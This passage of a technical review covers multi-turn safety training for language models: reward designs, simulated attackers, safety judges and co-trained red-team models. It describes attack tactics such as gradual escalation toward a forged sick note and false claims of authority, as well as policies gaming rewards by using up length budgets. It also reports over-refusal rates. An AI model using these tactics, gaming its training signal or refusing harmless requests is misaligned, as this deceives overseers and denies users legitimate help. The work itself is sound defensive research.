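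Much of that gain seems to come from discounting. With a factor of 0.99 per token, a reward 300 tokens later keeps only 5% of its value, while the same factor per reply leaves 97% after three replies. With no discount, the two versions were only about one point apart.

A critic doesn't require extra conversations, but training it takes time. In *CAPO*, updating the critic took 101 of the 190 seconds in each iteration. Generating the attempts took only 14 seconds, partly because the shop is a program. If a language model played the user, generation would take a larger share of the time.

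The alternative is to compare only replies that share a history, as REFUEL does with pairs. *RTPO* generates several new replies at each turn of a finished conversation and continues each one to the end. Three new replies to A's last message might score 1, 1 and 0, with advantages of 0.33, 0.33 and −0.67. Because all three replies inherit the same situation, its effect on the advantages cancels exactly. Training starts at the last turn and works backwards, so the continuations come from a policy that has already trained on the later turns.

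This takes many more samples. With $m$ new replies at each of $T$ turns, the policy writes

$$T + m\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

replies in total. For three new replies at each of four turns, that is 34 replies, of which only 12 enter the update. Four separate conversations would need 16 replies and could train on all of them. At ten turns, the totals are 175 and 40. A simulated user would also have to write a message for every extra exchange.

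The measured benefit of better credit assignment is small so far. Li, Cao and colleagues gave every method the same context and compared them on four sets of mathematics problems. Their method solved 79.1% of the problems on average, and the next best solved 78.2%. Their method led on three sets and trailed by two problems out of 30 on the fourth.

### Rewarding only the last reply

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains only the last reply, the least demanding of these options. It assumes that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. If an attacker steers the conversation to a point where the model would naturally begin by agreeing, the rest of the answer tends to comply too.

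ShallowDefend therefore has the policy begin every turn with a line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a line containing its decision, either COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply.

The user's side is scripted. Half of the scripts are harmful and use five kinds of multi-turn attack to pursue goals from AdvBench. The other half are harmless, ordinary dialogues of similar form and length. The policy writes fresh replies for up to seven turns, and the trainer generates 16 conversations from each script.

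One version of the reward uses the HarmBench-13B classifier as a judge. The last reply earns 1 if it refuses a harmful request or redirects the user without giving harmful content. In a harmless conversation, the last reply earns 1 only if it helps. This version also allows a third decision, SAFE-REDIRECT.

The other version scores the last turn with a rule. It is already known whether each script came from a harmful goal, so the turn earns 1 if the decision matches that fact and a reply follows it. The rule has no SAFE-REDIRECT option because redirecting and refusing would both be acceptable in a harmful conversation, leaving no single correct label to check.

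The table gives percentages. The safe rate is averaged over five multi-turn test sets, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. MHJ, one of the five, is a collection of attacks written by people.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, average safe | Llama, human attacks safe | Llama, XSTest refusals | Qwen3-8B, average safe | Qwen, human attacks safe | Qwen, XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 |
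| Decision prompt only | 66.3 | 44.3 | 8.0 | 71.8 | 46.9 | 14.8 |
| Imitation | 75.9 | 55.1 | 14.0 | 59.9 | 35.6 | 17.6 |
| DPO | 69.4 | 46.7 | 10.4 | 80.2 | 53.6 | 26.0 |
| SDGO | 60.6 | 39.1 | 11.6 | 47.9 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| MTSA | 69.2 | 47.1 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 70.9 | 38.4 |
| MUSE-D | 67.2 | 45.3 | 8.4 | 85.7 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| X-Boundary | 86.3 | 52.0 | 16.8 | 64.6 | 27.4 | 18.8 |
| ShallowDefend, judge | 92.9 | 71.1 | 21.6 | 87.6 | 63.1 | 16.8 |
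| ShallowDefend, rule | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 |

SDGO rewards a model using its own judgments of what is harmful, MUSE-D is the defence from *MUSE*, and X-Boundary separates harmful from harmless content in the model's internal representations. Every baseline trained on the same conversations. *MTSA* therefore trained without the red-team model that normally improves alongside the defender, so the table doesn't test that part of the method.

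Both versions of ShallowDefend have higher average safe rates than every baseline. On Qwen, though, the judge version's lead over MUSE-D is small enough that Ma, Liu and colleagues call the two comparable. The rule version leads clearly on average, but its margin of error overlaps with *MTSA*'s on the human-written attacks. DPO, *MTSA*, MUSE-D and X-Boundary brought no improvement on Qwen until the experimenters changed these methods' settings, so their scores depend partly on that tuning.

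The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the baselines apparently trained without the decision format, which itself has a large effect. On Qwen, the prompt alone produced more than half of the rule version's gain, but on Llama it produced only about a fifth. When Ma, Liu and colleagues kept the judge's reward on Llama but removed the decision line, safety fell on every test set. On human-written attacks it fell below the untrained model's level, so a last-turn reward does not explain the results by itself.

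Human-written attacks remain much harder to defend against than automated ones. On automated attacks with unfamiliar harmful goals from HarmBench, the Llama defenders gave safe replies 98% to 99.5% of the time. On MHJ this dropped to 71.1% with the judge and 58.5% with the rule. These tests replay fixed messages, so they don't measure how the defenders would fare against an attacker who adapts.

The clearest drawback is over-refusal. Llama refused 10.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts before training and about 21% afterwards. On XSB, a similar test, refusals rose from 30.0% to at least 50% for Llama, and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen with the rule. Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 6.20 to 5.21 with the judge and to 5.86 with the rule. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but those tests bypass the chat format and are a poor way to detect this kind of damage.

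### Why spreading the reward lost safety

Ma, Liu and colleagues also tried distributing the final reward over all the turns. Safety fell, and over-refusal dropped to its lowest level among the variations they tried. They argue that the early messages of an attack dominate the update because they are harmless and easy to answer, and that this teaches the policy to comply.

The decision format probably makes this worse. In a seven-turn attack, COMPLY may be the right decision six times and REFUSE only once. If all seven turns share the reward, the REFUSE turn contributes only a small part of the update.

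This is good evidence against spreading a single outcome over the turns of these scripts, but weaker evidence against turn-level rewards in general. The extra credit contained no new information about which reply had helped or hurt. The scripts also put the harmful request in the last message, so the last reply is the right one to train. A live simulated user might instead obtain the harmful answer at the third turn and thank the model at the fourth. A last-turn reward would then train the wrong reply.

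In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a signal that does distinguish between turns. A language model plays an upset or demanding user and, after every reply, updates two scores from 0 to 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the user's relationship with the assistant. The final scores determine the conversation's return, and the changes after each reply determine that turn's reward. If negative emotion falls by 10 points and the relationship score rises by 4, the turn's reward is $(0.10+0.04)/2 = 0.07$.

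Their method, CTC-GRPO, adds these turn rewards to the conversation's advantage only after subtracting their average:

$$A_t = A_{\text{conversation}} + \alpha\,(r_t - \bar r).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the turn signal. With $\alpha=1$, the safety marks as turn rewards and the last-reply score as the return, the replies in conversation A get advantages of −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and −1.25. Those in C get +0.25, −0.75, −0.75 and −0.75, so training now makes C's one safe reply more likely. The average in each conversation is still −0.5. Without subtracting the conversation's mean turn reward, A's replies would get 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which average +0.25 even though the conversation ended in a forgery.

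The difference was large when Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way. Scores run from −100 for a clear breakdown to 100 for success, and 0 means the user ended up no better or worse off.

| Training | All scenarios | Holding a boundary under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | −22.4 | −21.4 |
| Final outcome only | −4.9 | −16.0 |
| Turn rewards without centring | +10.0 | −2.0 |
| Turn rewards with centring | +22.4 | +0.2 |

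The scenarios about holding a boundary are the closest to safety training. In them, the model has to withstand pressure from the user without making the situation worse. None of the 15 untrained models compared scored above zero. Training on the final outcome barely improved the score, while turn rewards raised it to about zero.

The same model played the user in training and in this test. With a different model as the user, the trained policy's overall score was 16.6, still far above its −23.7 before training. A bigger obstacle for safety is that a user with a harmful aim may become friendlier when the policy complies, so rewarding improved mood could reward compliance. A safety trainer would have to track something else, such as how far the replies have already advanced the harmful goal.

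Turn-level credit has been less successful elsewhere. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) has the model that simulates the user or the tools score each turn. Using these scores lowered a 4-billion-parameter agent's multi-turn score from 35.62 to 33.00. The paper calls this design naive. The design's formula turns a neutral score of 0 into an advantage of +0.5, so it raised the probability even of turns that achieved nothing.

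*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel booking, persuasion and guessing games. How the whole conversation was scored mattered more than how credit was divided between turns, and training often collapsed with unmodified turn rewards. Qian, Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to sparse rewards. Their published formula may also be a problem, because it subtracts the group's average score for whole conversations from the reward for a single turn. In the four-conversation example, every safe reply would receive 1 − 3 = −2, even in the two perfect conversations.

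*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that search and use tools, also favours a reward based mainly on the outcome. It warns that frequent intermediate rewards can lead agents to exploit the scoring or avoid tools altogether. By contrast, *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) argues for a separate reward at each turn, because a single final reward gives noisy feedback over a long task.

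Turn-level information can be text rather than a number. *MIMESIS* converts the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The notes help supervise the agent during training, but the agent never has access to them while it is talking to the user.

The successful method in *EIBench* scored each turn by what the reply changed, and centred the scores to keep them from overriding the outcome. A safety judge that marks every early reply as safe would provide little information about what each reply changed. For scripts that end with the harmful request, the last-turn reward is simpler and has better evidence. With live users, the decisive turn can come anywhere, so there is a stronger case for identifying it.

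### Judges that disagree

All these schemes depend on the judge's verdicts, which vary widely. The table shows how often each of six judges rated the untrained Qwen3-8B's replies as safe in *ShallowDefend*.

| Judge | AdvBench attacks | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 49.2% | 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 77.1% | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 83.7% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4% | 93.1% |
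| HarmBench-13B | 52.7% | 71.8% |

The judges differ in strictness and also disagree about which attacks the model handles more safely. StrongREJECT rated the model much safer on the AdvBench attacks than on CoSafe, while Qwen3Guard rated it much safer on CoSafe. *MultiBreak* (2026), which introduces a set of multi-turn attacks, reports that two recent judges' attack success rates on the same models differed by about 30%. Its GPT-based judge also agreed poorly with people on replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3.

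*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that models are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A policy trained on their verdicts could improve at handling violent requests while learning little about avoiding bad financial advice.

Random mistakes are less serious than consistent ones. If a judge flips each verdict with probability $e$, a reply whose true score is $r$ gets an average score of

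$$(1-e)\,r + e\,(1-r) = e + (1-2e)\,r.$$

If the judge mislabels 15% of replies at random, the average score difference between safe and unsafe replies shrinks to 70% of its true size, but safe replies still score higher. Training takes longer but eventually teaches the policy to reply safely. But if the judge always passes harmful advice written in a professional tone, training can teach the policy to adopt that tone.

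Developers can combine several judges, check a sample of verdicts against human ratings, and evaluate the policy with judges that played no part in training. The last precaution is easy to get wrong. Ma, Liu and colleagues report results from five additional judges they describe as held out, but one of them, HarmBench-13B, supplied the reward for their judge version. HarmBench-13B is therefore an independent check only on the rule version, which ranked first or second among all methods in each of the 25 comparisons on Qwen.

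The rule avoids judge errors during training, but it works only if a conversation that starts from a harmful goal still ends with a harmful request. A live user may drift off task and end with a harmless question, and the rule would then reward the policy for refusing it. The rule therefore suits fixed scripts better than live users, unless something checks that the last request is still harmful.

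### Refusing everything

The standard way to keep a policy from refusing everything is to reward helpful answers to harmless requests. In ShallowDefend, an equal mixture of harmful and harmless dialogues was not enough to prevent over-refusal. Adding harmless dialogues reduced over-refusal only slightly, while adding harmful ones improved resistance to human attacks but sharply increased over-refusal.

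One likely reason is that ordinary chat contains few requests that look suspicious, so a policy can learn to help with holiday plans and still refuse a clinic manager who wants a sample sick note. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) adds ambiguous prompts to address this, although it works with single requests. It uses a safety reward for harmful prompts and a separate task-completion reward for harmless and ambiguous ones. This balanced safety and refusals better than using one preference score for all prompts.

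How the trainer combines scores also matters. Suppose an unnecessary refusal gets 1.0 for safety, 0.9 for honesty and 0.1 for usefulness. The average is 0.67, but the minimum is 0.1. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a minimum in the reward for harmless prompts so that a high safety score cannot make up for a low usefulness score. It also applies a KL penalty on those prompts alone, where the policy's earlier behaviour was already acceptable. Hu and colleagues' weighted sum in *SaFeR-Steer* allows more trade-offs between the scores, and some co-training methods normalise each kind of reward separately.

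Harmless examples may be needed more at some stages of training than at others. *CHASE* (2026) uses GRPO to find occasional refusals of disguised attacks, then trains the model to imitate the successful ones. According to the paper, harmless examples were unnecessary during GRPO but critical during imitation, where it uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Imitating a large set of refusals gives the model no comparison with a better, more helpful answer.

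In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) found that over-refusal can also be a problem of assigning credit within a single reply. They reward a reasoning model for exploring a harmful interpretation of a request in its private reasoning, and separately for giving a safe final answer. They do this to help the model tell ambiguous requests from dangerous ones before it decides whether to refuse.

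When they added the two rewards together and applied the total to every token, the reasoning became steadily more harmful and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the text fixed this. With this change, their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size that they tested. They did not test this in multi-turn conversations. A model that deliberately writes harmful reasoning would also be risky if users could read that reasoning.

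### Using up the budget and never answering

A policy can also exploit the length limits. Ma, Liu and colleagues found that when only the whole conversation had a limit, the policy wrote ever longer answers to the easy early messages, leaving little or no room to answer the difficult request that followed. A truncated or missing reply is unlikely to contain anything harmful, so a judge that checks only for harm may mark it safe.

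Their remedy is a separate limit of 2,048 tokens for each turn, which makes the trick much harder but not impossible. Six replies of maximum length would still fill the conversation's budget of 12,288 tokens, and some conversations have seven turns. A developer could prevent this by reserving room for the last reply or by lowering the limit per turn.

The rule-based reward can be exploited in a different way. If only the decision counted, the policy could write REFUSE and stop, or use the entire turn to assess the user's intentions, without ever writing a reply. ShallowDefend therefore gives no reward when the reply is empty. This check doesn't measure the reply's quality, so in a harmless conversation, COMPLY followed by a useless sentence would still earn the full reward.

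The policy might also write REFUSE and then help anyway. Ma, Liu and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the model writes its decision first and its reply normally follows that decision. When they replaced the decision with REFUSE in 104 test attacks, even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. When they forced COMPLY instead, the untrained models became much less safe, while the trained models remained considerably safer than the untrained ones. Training had evidently changed how the models replied as well as which label they chose.

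That is reassuring for these models, but longer training that rewards only the label could weaken the link between label and reply. *SafeGRPO* (2025), which trains models that handle images and text, rewards both the safety label and the behaviour that follows. Removing either reward lowered safety on all its tests. A developer who rewards only the label could send a sample of replies to a judge and withhold the reward whenever a reply contradicts its label.

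## Simulated users that adapt to the model

Unlike ShallowDefend's scripted users, a live simulated user can aim each message at what the policy has just written.

### What reading the last reply adds

Suppose a policy refuses flatly half the time and offers a harmless alternative with its refusal the other half. After a flat refusal, it gives in to 20% of users who insist and to 5% of those who approach the request through a related topic. After a refusal with an alternative, these rates are reversed. A scripted user's tactic is fixed before the refusal, so it succeeds 12.5% of the time with either tactic. A simulated user that reads the refusal can pick the better tactic and succeed 20% of the time. If the judge marks each conversation as a pass or a fail, GRPO can learn only from groups that contain both, and the share of five-conversation groups that do rises from 49% to 67%.

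In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) measured how much feedback helps an attacker. They gave a frozen language model a fixed number of attempts to make another model break its developer's instructions. The attempts were either independent or sequential, with the attacker seeing the target's response to each attempt before writing the next. The attacker succeeded more often with feedback, and the advantage was clearest when it had many attempts. However, it was revising a single message, and the target saw none of the earlier attempts. In a conversation, earlier refusals stay in the history, where they could make the next refusal more likely.

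### Kinds of pressure

Gradual escalation depends most on the policy's own replies, because each request builds on something the policy has already provided. The doctor's-note conversation works this way, as do some training scenarios in *GPT-Red*, where an ordinary conversation about fixing software drifts towards harmful help over several turns.

Insistence is easier to script, since a user can repeat a request or complain about a refusal without reading it closely. A live simulated user can also respond to the policy's reason for refusing. For example, if the policy says that only a clinician can issue a sick note, the user can claim to be one.

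Appeals to authority, such as a claim to run a clinic, and appeals to distress are harder to handle because the policy usually can't check them and they are sometimes true. Distress can be a pretext for a harmful request, but when it is the real reason for the conversation, a refusal that looks safe may be a poor reply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a model update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that aimed to help ChatGPT recognise distress, respond with care and guide people towards support. OpenAI reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%.

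Simulated users who sound risky but are harmless also work better when they can adapt. If the policy asks the clinic manager what the template is for, an adaptive manager can explain, so the policy can be rewarded for asking. An attacker can answer the same question with a lie, so the policy needs practice with both kinds of user to learn how much to trust an explanation.

### How SaFeR-Steer generates its conversations

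Hu and colleagues apply several of these kinds of pressure to models that read both images and text. They take single questions about images from public datasets and have GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-VL-32B expand each into a list of two to ten user messages. Some lists are harmless, some disguise their aim, and others follow a known attack strategy, such as role-play, a claim of professional authority or an emotional appeal. They keep lists of this last kind only if they obtained at least a partial harmful answer from a fixed target model. They also add noise or misleading text to about a tenth of the images.

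The policy first undergoes supervised training on 12,934 dialogues, which average 6.35 turns. To generate the dialogues, GPT-4o-mini rewrites each planned user message to fit the conversation, Gemini-3-Pro answers it, and GPT-5.2 scores the replies. The dialogues are then filtered by the safety of their least safe reply and by their average helpfulness.

The reinforcement-learning stage uses 2,000 other lists, averaging 8.33 messages each. Hu and colleagues chose these lists because the risk in them depends on the conversation history. After each of the policy's replies, the Safety Tutor receives the conversation so far and the next planned message. It rewrites that message in the same output that contains its marks.

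The rewrite depends on how the policy responded. If the policy refused flatly, the tutor presses the point. If it refused and suggested a safe topic, the tutor accepts the suggestion and tries to work back to the original aim. If it provided any of what was requested, the tutor asks for more. For example, if the policy declines to write a sick note but offers to explain an employer's requirements, the tutor could ask what a note meeting those requirements would contain. The policy therefore gets practice at keeping the alternatives it offers safe.

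The tutor's safety scale runs from 1 to 10. Full compliance scores 1, a refusal that still leaks useful steps scores 4, and a firm refusal that offers nothing else scores 8. To score 10, the policy has to refuse neutrally, offer a related safe topic and end with a question that guides the user towards it.

The usefulness score adds little because the rubric derives it from the safety score. A harmful reply gets 1 for usefulness, a flat refusal gets 8, and a refusal with full marks for safety gets 10. Every passing score on the safety scale describes a refusal, and the scale has no entry for a good answer to a harmless question. The tutor may still handle such questions sensibly, but the rubric contains no guidance on penalising over-refusal.

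### A reward based on the worst reply so far

Hu and colleagues want one unsafe reply to affect the score of the whole conversation. If $s_j$ is the safety mark of reply $j$, the running minimum and running average after turn $t$ are

$$m_t = \min_{j \le t} s_j, \qquad \bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} s_j.$$

The reward for the turn and the return for the conversation are then

$$\tilde r_t = \alpha\, m_t + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{s}_t, \qquad R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t,$$

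where $\alpha$ is a weight whose value they do not report. The advantage is again the return minus the group's average.

The table applies this to conversations A to D from the discussion of credit assignment, with safe replies marked 1, unsafe ones 0, and an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.5.

| Conversation | Safety marks | Running minimum | Running average | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
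| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0.75 | 3.375 | +0.15 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | +0.77 |
| C | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 | 1.54 | −1.69 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | +0.77 |

Conversation A ends in a forged note but scores slightly above the group average of 3.23, so this update would make all of its replies more likely, including the forgery. A's advantage was zero with a plain sum of the marks.

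The cause is that an unsafe reply lowers the minimum and the average from that turn onwards, and a failure at the last turn has no later turns to affect. If a conversation contains one unsafe reply, at turn $t$, its return falls by

$$\alpha\,(T-t+1) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j=t}^{T}\frac{1}{j}.$$

In a four-turn conversation with $\alpha = 0.5$, this penalty is 3.04 for a failure at the first turn and 0.625 for one at the last. In an eight-turn conversation, the penalties are 5.36 and 0.56. With a plain sum, the penalty would be 1 in every case. For any $\alpha$ below 1, the reward penalises a last-turn failure less than a plain sum does, although Hu and colleagues describe it as a penalty for late failures.

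The reward still favours a safe ending, but less strongly than a plain sum does. Refusing the final request would have raised A's advantage by 0.47, compared with 0.75 under the plain sum.

The formula also gives little reward for recovery. If C had followed its unsafe second reply with two safe ones, its return would have risen by only 0.42, compared with 2 for a plain sum, because later safe replies can't raise the minimum. The formula suits cases where an early concession spoils everything after it. If a gradual attack does its harm in the final reply, a developer would need to give that reply more weight.

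### What each ingredient contributed

Hu and colleagues tested several versions of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 3,227 held-out dialogues with GPT-5-nano as the judge. The table gives the percentage of dialogues that met their thresholds for safety and for helpfulness, averaged over five test sets.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55 | 27.13 |
| Single-turn imitation | 21.77 | 41.92 |
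| Single-turn imitation, then GRPO | 17.14 | 32.39 |
| Multi-turn imitation | 41.61 | 57.57 |
| Multi-turn imitation, then GRPO (full method) | 55.54 | 70.24 |
| Full method without the adaptive user | 51.09 | 63.96 |
| Full method without the minimum-and-average reward | 51.09 | 65.91 |
| Full method without the supervised start | 24.48 | 42.44 |

Imitating stored dialogues accounts for roughly 70% of the total improvement in safety, whichever stage is credited first. It raised safety by 29 points, and reinforcement learning then added another 14. Without the supervised start, reinforcement learning still gained 12 points. The low score of 24.48 therefore mostly reflects the missing benefit of imitation, and is weak evidence that reinforcement learning fails without a good starting point.

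Removing the adaptive user lowered the average score by 4.5 points, with losses ranging from 2.1 points on one test set to 7.2 on another. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of a user who reads the model's replies, and it suggests that about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning would remain without such a user. Sampling error in each average is only about one point, but Hu and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

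Removing the minimum-and-average reward also lowered the score by 4.5 points, so the formula helped even though it treats last-turn failures leniently. This may be because the test dialogues can become risky at any turn after a safe opening, and the test averages the marks over the whole dialogue. No version lacked both features, so the effect of removing both is unknown.

GRPO on single prompts lowered conversational safety from 21.77 to 17.14, although most of the drop came from two of the five test sets. GRPO on conversations raised conversational safety from 41.61 to 55.54. It raised safety on five sets of single prompts only from 79.85 to 81.84, so most of its benefit appeared in longer exchanges.

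Some improvements did not require multi-turn data. SaFeR-VLM, an earlier method that trains on single turns, scored 55.19 on multi-turn safety with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 50.31 for multi-turn imitation and 64.89 for the full method.

Hu and colleagues also used survival analysis, a method for studying how long something lasts before it fails. They define failure as the first reply with a safety mark below 2, on the test judge's scale from −3 to 3, and estimate the share of dialogues that remain free of failure after turn $t$ as

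$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{j \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of dialogues that reach turn $j$ without an earlier failure, and $d_j$ is the number that fail there. A dialogue that ends early still counts in $n_j$ for every turn it reaches. Suppose 10 of 100 dialogues fail at turn 2, another 10 end safely after that turn, and 8 of the remaining 80 fail at turn 3. The estimate after turn 3 is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

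The trained models had higher survival curves than the untrained models on all five test sets and at both model sizes. The trained models' curves often stayed above one half for all ten turns, which corresponds to a failure rate below about 7% per turn if the rate is constant. The untrained models' curves often fell below one half. Hu and colleagues say that training shifted failures to later turns, but a model that fails less often at every turn would also have a higher curve.

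### How far to trust the comparison

The thresholds make these scores hard to interpret as rates of harm. A dialogue passes the safety test only if its replies average at least 2.8 out of 3, and the judge is instructed to give 0 to a reply that only refuses. One such refusal in a ten-turn dialogue lowers the average to 2.7 even if every other reply is perfect, so the dialogue fails. The untrained model's score of 12.55 therefore does not mean that it gave harmful answers in 87% of dialogues. Flat refusals also count as failures in the survival analysis.

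The Safety Tutor favors the same style of refusal as the test judge, so some of the improvement may come from learning to add a safe alternative. That is useful, but it differs from learning to withhold harmful content. The helpfulness scores are also limited, because the judge does not mark a correct refusal as unhelpful. Hu and colleagues report no separate test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so their results provide little evidence about over-refusal.

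Scores are also lower on conversations than on single prompts partly because a conversation gives the model more chances to fail. TIS, another single-turn method, scored 73.20 on single prompts and 26.94 on dialogues. If each of eight replies independently had a 73.2% chance of a perfect mark, all eight would be perfect only 8% of the time. This calculation doesn't predict the dialogue score, because the dialogue test allows a small lapse and many of its turns are harmless, but it shows that a large drop can occur even if the conversation history has no effect on the model.

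Hu and colleagues built the test dialogues with much the same generators and filters as the training dialogues. Two of the five test sets also come from datasets whose training portions supplied seeds. Safety improved by 28 and 40 points on those two sets, and by 64 and 43 points on two sets from datasets not used for training, so the overlap doesn't explain the gains. But Hu and colleagues used the same method to turn questions into conversations for all five sets, and they did not test on multi-turn benchmarks from other teams.

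The tests also appear to use fixed user messages. In a published example, the untrained and trained models receive the same four messages, even though their replies differ. Such a test could miss the main benefit of training with an adaptive user, so the 4.5-point difference may understate that benefit. Testing with a second live simulated user, run on a different model with different instructions, would be better.

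Using one model as both attacker and judge is efficient because one call produces both the marks and the next message. It also lets the attack target the weakness that the marks identify. However, the two roles share the same blind spots, so if the tutor fails to recognise a kind of harmful advice, it will probably neither penalise that advice nor ask for more of it. A wrong mark can also lead to the wrong attack. For example, if the tutor mistakes a partial leak for a good refusal, it rewards the leak and then changes the subject instead of pressing for more.

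Hu and colleagues keep the Safety Tutor's instructions fixed and do not train it to win, so training does not reward it for giving misleading scores. An attacker that trains against the policy would be rewarded for misleading scores if it also supplied them. A separate judge avoids that problem and can correct some of the attacker's errors, but it requires an extra model call.

### What AI companies say about their own training

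OpenAI describes this kind of multi-turn training in its work on GPT-Red, an internal red-team model. In some scenarios, GPT-Red steers a conversation towards a harmful request over several turns. A rubric measures how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one, and the defender learns to lower that score. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that do not resemble a plausible user's conversation. They also reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a translation or another superficial change, because the answer would give the user nothing new.

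OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the finished red-team model generated prompt injections for training the released model GPT-5.6. Prompt injections are instructions planted in a message or in material such as a web page to make the model disobey its developer or user. Neither the paper nor the announcement describes GPT-5.6 holding multi-turn conversations with GPT-Red during training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on attempts to obtain prohibited content. According to the paper, OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training starting with GPT-5.2, while the announcement gives GPT-5.3 as the first.

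OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) both include tests of multi-turn attacks and mental-health conversations with adversarial simulated users. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying to the user or agreeing too readily. In separate tests of its 5.1 models, Anthropic found that safety instructions on claude.ai improved how the models handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn settings.

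Tests like these need much of the same infrastructure as training, but they do not show how a company trained its model. Neither these tests nor OpenAI's account of GPT-Red can show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind trains on live conversations with simulated users. If a company did train and test its model with the same simulated user, a good test result could partly reflect the model's familiarity with that user.

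## Training the attacker and the defender together

The Safety Tutor in SaFeR-Steer adapts its messages to the policy, but its weights never change. A policy that trains against it for long enough can learn its attack patterns. Co-training updates the attacker's weights as well, so that the policy, now called the defender, faces attacks that target its remaining weaknesses.

### What a fixed attacker stops teaching

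Suppose a fixed attacker uses one tactic 90% of the time, and the defender initially fails half of all attacks. After the defender learns to resist that tactic, it can still fail half of the other 10%, but it passes 95% of attacks overall. If the judge scores each attempt only as pass or fail, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts have identical scores and give GRPO no learning signal, even though a user who prefers one of the other tactics still succeeds half the time.

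In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a defender trained on stored attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless in training but did worse on unfamiliar tests. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-14B was 74.2% before training and 50.5% after training on stored attacks. The rate was 37.2% after training with their method, Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles.

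Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained separate attacker and defender models using AdvGame. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded against 8.5% of the time when the defender had trained with a learning attacker, and 16.6% of the time when it had trained with an attacker that had learned only the required output format. On HarmBench the difference was negligible, at 4.7% and 5.1%. Wallace and colleagues also found that defenders became more robust, and did so faster, when attackers trained alongside them than when attackers were frozen and prompted.

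In the *MAGIC* ablation, by contrast, the defender resisted attacks better when it trained against a frozen attacker. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, compared with 19.8% when the attacker kept learning. But this defender answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 94.5% for the co-trained one, and its general answers were worse. In that experiment, co-training mainly reduced the side effects of safety training.

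None of these frozen attackers had gone through full reinforcement learning, so the learning attackers were stronger as well as more adaptive. The experiments cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. A fairer control would be to train a new defender against a frozen copy of the fully trained attacker.

### The game and its equilibrium

Liu and colleagues describe co-training as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $x$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes a reply $y$, and a reward model gives the pair a score $r(x,y)$. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender tries to raise it:

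$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\ y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium replies safely to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1, the lowest possible. Since the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, the score at equilibrium is also −1. But the defender could raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two strategies were not an equilibrium.

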